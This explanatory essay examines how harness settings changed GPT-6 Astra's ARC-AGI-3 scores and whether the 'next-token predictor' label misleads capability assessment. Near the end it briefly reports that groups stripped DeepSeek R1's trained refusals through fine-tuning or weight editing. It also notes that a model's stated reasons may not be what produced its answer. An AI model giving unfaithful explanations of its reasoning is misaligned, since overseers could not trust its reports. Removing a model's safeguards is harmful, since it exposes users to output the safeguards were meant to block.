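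OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. This reasoning is the chain of thought that OpenAI's models write before their visible reply. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, that limit allows at most 42 frames of the game. ARC Prize's page on Astra doesn't repeat these details, so the September version may have differed.

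The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses context-management features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary instead of dropping it.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table shows the scores and costs on the semi-private set, 55 environments that ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers for testing.

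| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

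The two headline scores come from different effort levels, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. Even the most expensive run with the Provider Adapter cost less than the cheapest Standard run, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Repeated attempts don't explain the gap either, because ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run. But 99.9% is the best of six adapter scores, and the small differences among them may be due to chance.

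### How much of the gap is memory

Both harnesses gave Astra some memory. With the Standard harness, Astra had to decide what would matter later and write it down, while the adapter kept much more automatically. According to OpenAI, a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before every action. When OpenAI turned on both features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

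That experiment, like ARC Prize's, changed both features together, so neither experiment shows how much each feature contributed. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even at an effort level of "none", when Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve.

Some of the gain may also come from causes other than remembering more. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning left in the conversation, so a harness that removes it runs them under conditions unlike those in training. Dropping only the oldest messages also keeps the context window nearly full for much of the game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. Compaction shortens the input, so it could help even if the summary preserved no information that would otherwise have been lost.

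Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Without private reasoning, Astra may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. Recording the length of those replies at each effort level could test this.

### Like for like, or saturated

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models across companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score and claims that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling.

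Both positions fit the results. With the adapter, Astra's score is so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish Astra from a better system. Its score with the Standard harness could still improve a lot.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that this adapter result is "effectively reaching human parity". ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score. It says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

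Testing every model through the same interface can still be unfair to some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark. The Provider Adapter seems to meet his conditions, since it uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

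### Better models and better harnesses

Scores also rose quickly without the adapter. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, scored 0.50% in the April version of the paper. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model at the end of June. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

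People then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. The table shows the comparisons separately.

| Comparison | Environments | What changed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, both with ARC Prize's minimal interface | Semi-private | Model | 7.8% and 62.7% |
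| Astra at maximum effort, Standard and adapter | Semi-private | Harness | 62.7% and 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness and OpenAI's settings | Public | Harness | 13.3% and 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness, Astra with the adapter | Semi-private | Both | 7.8% and 99.9% |

The Next Web's headline, by contrast, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction, so Astra's near-perfect score also required a better model. The harness's effect also varies with effort, since switching to the adapter added 35.9 points for Astra at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort.

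The third row also uses different environments, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The paper calls the public games easier than the private ones, while the testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the paper's description.

### Harnesses built around the games

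Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public environments, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, including environments the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves, so the frames didn't all have to fit in the context window. On a variant of one environment, TR87, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

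The paper concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. In its own example, though, the gain apparently did carry over to TR87, which wasn't one of the three environments the researchers were given, but not to BP35. Two games are too few to establish how often gains carry over. The TR87 result does show that the model could read the grids and choose valid actions, so the format didn't cause its earlier failure there.

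Memory and tools don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, a general harness with memory and code execution, at 5.2% on the public set. Another entry, in which six agent roles work together through shared files and build a program that models the game, is listed at 38.1%. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify scores on this leaderboard.

At the other extreme, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public environments by replaying human solutions, so its score doesn't measure a model's ability at all.

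In an intermediate case, a model can build its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a protected environment for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together and notes that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

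### Pokémon and unfamiliar games

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had done much better in mathematics and in longer games. It had completed Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people many hours, with a harness that gave it only images of the screen. On ARC-AGI-3, it made little progress with games that people usually finish or abandon within minutes. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the ARC-AGI-3 harness only after examining the model's attempts.

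The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. FireRed came out in 2004, and the web is full of guides to it, so the model could have known the goals, the map and much of the solution before it started. A model starts ARC-AGI-3 without that kind of knowledge. OpenAI also doesn't explain what the Pokémon harness kept between moves. A better comparison is OpenAI's example of Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of its daily challenges in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which uses both preserved reasoning and compaction. But the model may have known the first game in the series, and one win isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

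### What to report with a score

To separate the contribution of a model from that of its harness, researchers need to test the same model with different harnesses and different models with the same one. A reader also needs to know:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- what the harness keeps, summarises and discards, including private reasoning
- which tools the model can use, and whether the harness's designers had seen the test or similar tasks
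- which set of tasks the score covers, how many runs it comes from, and any limits on actions or cost

The effort level can also cause confusion about scores. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published version gave a higher figure. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the higher figure matches its result at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two runs.

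ARC Prize supplies much of this information. It publishes its testing code and replays of the games, labels each harness, and leaves tools off unless it states otherwise. However, all twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 its policy allows. Only OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter preserved, so outsiders can measure how much the adapter raised the score but can't check which parts of Astra's earlier reasoning were responsible.

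## Whether "mere next-token predictor" misleads when capabilities are assessed

GPT-6 Astra wrote one token at a time with both harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, so calling it a "next-token predictor" can't explain why its scores were so different. Yet people often use the phrase to settle what a model can do. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper's response in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), calls such statements "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but still mislead.

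The published dispute is largely about whether a model's output format or its training objective implies a limit on its abilities.

### The original parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where they asked whether language models were getting too big. They were concerned about energy use, cost, and collections of web text too large to document. As Lin notes, their claim that models combine pieces of language without reference to meaning was only one part of this critique.

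The paper's most useful point for assessors is that people tend to see meaning in fluent text whether or not there is any behind it, so they may overrate the system that wrote it. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She says it was meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language, and she doesn't apply it to AI as a whole. The warning is sound, since even small models that reasoned badly wrote fluent steps in the early chain-of-thought tests.

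Bender and colleagues also write that language models succeed only in tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This limit excludes less than it seems to, because a Turing machine also manipulates symbols without reference to their meaning, and it can carry out any algorithm. But if the text lacks the necessary information, such as whether a particular door is locked today, more computation won't supply it.

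"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as any system trained to predict strings of text, from n-gram models, which count short sequences of words, to GPT-3. It notes that n-gram models mostly helped other software choose among possible transcriptions or translations, whereas transformers could summarise text and answer questions after a little retraining. Because the label "next-token predictor" covers both, an assessor can't use it to tell which tasks a particular system can do. The label also leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

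People have wrongly inferred specific limits from the general description "next-token predictor". A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls an earlier paper claiming that no "pure LM" could correctly complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, didn't begin to struggle with such sums until the numbers had more than three digits.

### Any writer fits the description

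Suppose a writer always chooses the noun first and then puts the right article in front of it. The writer produces "an astronomer" 60% of the time, "a baker" 30% and "a biologist" 10%. A next-token predictor can match this writer exactly, even though it has to output the article first. For any distribution over texts, the required next-token probabilities are

$$P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\frac{P(\text{text begins with }x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P(\text{text begins with }x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

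If each word is one token, the predictor gives "an" a probability of 60% and "a" 40%. After "a", it gives "baker" 30/40, or 75%, and "biologist" 25%. Multiplying the word probabilities in each text gives back that text's original probability. For example, "a baker" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30%.

The predictor still has to do the writer's planning, because it can give "an" the correct probability only if it has already worked out how likely each possible noun is. A novelist, or a program that prints only valid proofs, can be described as a next-token predictor in the same way, so the output format doesn't limit ability. The format isn't evidence of ability either, because a program that types random letters also fits the description.

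A real network may be unable to compute these probabilities, for example, when a transformer has too few layers to track a long list of swaps in one pass. But we have to study the network to find such a limit.

Piper asks why models can write deliberately surprising text if all they do is produce the most likely next token. This argument is weaker than her others, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation once a user has asked for one. The example shows how much a request can change the probabilities, but not that the model has stopped predicting tokens.

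### From the objective to the method

Piper's article drew the objection that later training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander answers that the phrase "confuses levels of optimization". Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a math problem thinks about neither and uses steps they learned, such as carrying the one. Similarly, he argues, training for prediction shaped the network, but the network's method for solving a problem can be quite different.

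His best evidence is a study of how Claude predicts line breaks. In text with lines of roughly equal length, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that with the usual width. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents both numbers as positions on curves that wind through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against the other. A separate dimension for each count would be wasteful, while a single dimension would make the counts hard to tell apart. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but the training objective didn't specify this method of doing it.

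This shows that the objective doesn't determine the method, but the method may still be a poor one. In the star puzzle, models trained on the same objective learned to look up the next link instead of working out the path. Alexander accepts that each system's training gives it particular strengths and weaknesses. He also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. His main point doesn't depend on this comparison, which relies on a theory of the brain.

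Knowing the training objective can still help an assessor. McCoy and colleagues used it to decide where to look for errors in the cipher tests, but they had to run the tests to find out how large the effect was. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes the related argument that forecasters should be cautious about ruling out advanced abilities, because nobody knows which ones next-token training can or can't produce.

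### Are fine-tuning and tools only layers?

Piper tested the base version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with an invented story about the first president to resign under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it wrote about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. It treated both the question and the instruction as text to continue. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots comes from the training done after the base model is built.

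A reader objected in a comment on the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning and hidden prompts shift the predictions, but that nearly all the information is already in the base model.

Piper gives later training too much credit. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper acknowledges, and larger base models do much better. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named the right president before it drifted off the subject. With enough attempts, base models also solve many of the mathematics problems that versions with later training solve. But the reader's point about information doesn't establish how well a model can use it, and a solution that a base model finds once in a million attempts is of little practical use.

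"Layer" is also a poor description of fine-tuning, which changes the base model's own weights. Tools are more like a layer, because a developer can remove them without changing the weights, but they can still affect what the system can do. Someone may accept "only layers on a predictor" as a description of how the system is built and still not know how it will perform.

### Explanations without checks

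Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models are stochastic at their core but appear to reason abductively, which means inferring a likely cause from an effect, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Models learn from explanations that people wrote, so they can produce text that reads like a considered explanation without checking whether it is true.

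In one example from Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, then says the battery is most likely "based on your description", although the user has described only the cold. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often models cite information they weren't given. The concern is still reasonable, because tests with planted hints have found that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

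They anticipate the objection that reasoning models are different, and reply that GPT-5.1's hidden reasoning is itself token completion, which the model uses as a scratchpad before it answers. This describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't imply that models have the same abilities with and without a scratchpad, and the experiments with permutations show that they don't.

Floridi and colleagues also say that models don't test their explanations against reality unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". That may be fair about the model alone. But someone assessing a coding agent needs to know whether it corrects its program when the harness runs the tests and reports a failure, and they can't learn that from a claim about the model's core. Some checking also happens without outside help. When von Recum and colleagues inserted false statements into reasoning models'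 chains of thought, the models usually recovered.

A model that has learned only the template of a problem may fail when the wording or format changes slightly, while a person would adapt. An assessor can test for this by changing a familiar problem and seeing whether the score drops. GPT-4, for example, does worse on rare shift ciphers than on common ones.

### What counts as knowing or reasoning

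In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan distinguishes what people can justifiably say about a bare model from what they can say about the system that contains it. Floridi and colleagues cite his example of asking who first walked on the Moon. For a bare model, this amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in the training text. The model can answer "Neil Armstrong" without consulting any record of the Moon landing. Shanahan also warns against unthinkingly applying the intuitions people use with one another to AI systems. If a chatbot searches an archive before it answers, it is reasonable to say that the system consulted a source, but not that the model alone did.

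The Moon example can mislead people into thinking that a model looks up the most common continuation. Most long prompts have never appeared before. In Lee's test, five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. If each swap involves two people, there are 10 possible swaps at each step and $10^{1000}$ possible lists of swaps. The models that gave the right final arrangement can't have relied on how often each list had appeared with its answer.

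In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that what people call reasoning in language models is inference, meaning prediction from data. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a distribution over the next token to every text that fits in the context window. Training fits the model to the data but doesn't require it to treat logically equivalent texts the same way, so any logical consistency comes from patterns in the data.

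Højer proposes two measures of that consistency. Let $t(x)$ be a version of text $x$ with the same logic but different wording, and let $c$ be the conclusion that follows from $x$. A consistent model should satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y\left|P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid t(x))\right|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(c\mid x)\ge1-\delta$$

for small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Suppose a prompt says that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, and asks whether Ann is taller than Cleo. The model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. With three other names, it gives 85% and 15%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.10, so $\epsilon$ has to be at least that large, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.15 to cover both versions.

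These are sensible things to measure, but Højer reports no values for any model. The measures also apply only to the next token, so they leave out whatever the model could work out in writing first. An objective that doesn't require consistency may still produce some. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also encourages consistency indirectly, since a model that changes its answer when only the names change will lose some reward.

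*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that transformers aren't Markov chains, because they learn internal representations instead of recording how often one token follows another. Højer's description is formally correct if the whole context window counts as the current state. But the window has too many possible states for a network to store probabilities for each one, so the network has to compute them. Calling the network a Markov kernel doesn't limit how sophisticated that computation can be. The description also covers only the model, not a system with external memory.

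Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, start from similar facts but reach the opposite conclusion. They think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but not reasoning models, which can use their own written steps to test an approach, detect an error and try again. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can consist purely of behaviour. They accept that models lack common sense and grounding in the physical world, and that one wrong step can make the answer wrong.

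Both conclusions depend heavily on definitions. Højer requires logical and systematic thinking, while Kempt and Lavie require only the right kind of behaviour. Someone could accept all the experiments and still choose either word, so that choice doesn't help predict a score.

Kempt and Lavie's stronger argument is that "ontological determinations are not determinations about prowess". A model may work differently from a person without being worse at a task. They discuss a 2024 proof by van Rooij and colleagues that recreating human-like cognition by computation is intractable, meaning it would take impossibly large resources. Even if the proof is right, a model doesn't have to recreate human cognition to repair a program or solve an equation.

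Subbarao Kambhampati's group objects more narrowly to calling intermediate tokens "thinking", since its maze models benefited even from invalid traces. Renaming the tokens wouldn't change what they contribute to an answer, which an assessor still has to test for each task.

Bender and colleagues fear that the public will overrate fluent systems, while Kempt and Lavie fear that people who think of models as parrots will underrate them, which could leave those people more exposed to risks and weaken demand for regulation. Lin cites user studies in which human-like interface features changed how people judged accuracy and risk. None of these works tests whether people who think of a model as a next-token predictor judge its abilities less accurately.

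### Mistaking a bare score for a limit

Someone who believes that a model is "really" just a predictor may regard its immediate answer as its true ability and written reasoning or memory as outside help. This leads them to test the model without either and conclude that it cannot do any task it fails. Qwen3.8-27B combined pairs of permutations correctly 3% of the time when tested this way and 96% of the time with written steps. The 3% figure correctly measures what the model can do without visible reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors chains of thought, but it is a very poor estimate of the model's ability to combine permutations.

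Removing memory can have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness managed the model's memory.

How people work with a model can also hide what it can do. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases and scoring rules, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

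In the first trial, the 16-point lead measured how well GPT-4 did by itself on written cases, and the 2-point difference measured how much it helped doctors who used it in their own way. Someone who looked only at the doctors with GPT-4 might have concluded that the model had little to offer, and the model's score alone would have been a bad forecast of how much it would help those doctors.

A failed test therefore establishes a limit only if there is also reason to expect failure under other conditions, such as a proof about the network's depth or repeated failures with good prompts, written reasoning and suitable tools. It would be equally wrong to dismiss every failure by saying nobody has found the right prompt yet, since that prompt might have to contain the solution.

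### Crediting the model with the system's work

The opposite error is to attribute everything a system achieves to its model. For example, crediting GPT-4.1 mini with the Tower of Hanoi strategy supplied in its prompt would be wrong.

Lin's own examples show how easily the contributions of a model and its tools get mixed up. He writes of GeneGPT, which gave the model Codex access to genomics databases, that "the predictor is unchanged; the system is not". If so, the high score belongs to the system, and Codex may know no more about genes than before. He also cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers, which answered questions about the literature with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for experts with full internet access. Lin attributes the improvement to retrieval and organisation around the same model, but this comparison is between a system and people. Measuring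 what retrieval added would require giving the same questions to the model without retrieval.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs, scores them with an automatic evaluator, and keeps improving the better ones. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin attributes the novelty in such systems to search guided by an evaluator, not to the model alone. The model's proposals still matter, since the evaluator can only select from them. Running the same search with a weaker model would help to show how much they matter.

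Piper's strongest evidence of what current models can do also comes from a system. She was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she told Claude Code that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the file, read the message and fixed the problem while she did other work. The tool gave Claude access to her files, whereas a model in an ordinary chat window would have had to ask her for the screenshot and the code. But access to files doesn't explain how Claude understood the message and found the fault.

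Piper concludes from experiences like this that, for almost any computer task, the best prediction is that Claude will do what a very smart, motivated person would do. One reader called this hyperbolic, pointing out that Claude Code couldn't really operate software through a graphical interface. The rule also fails on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, scored 0.50% on games that people had completed. Judging a model by a general impression of its intelligence can mislead as much about a particular task as calling it a "next-token predictor".

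Assessors can make the same error about safety. Lin reports that DeepSeek's official app monitors conversations with R1 and interrupts or overwrites answers on politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. R1 was also trained to refuse some of these questions, so someone who tests only the app can't tell which refusals come from the model. The test also doesn't show what a downloaded copy will refuse, because downloaded copies lack the app's filters, and independent groups have removed many of the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.
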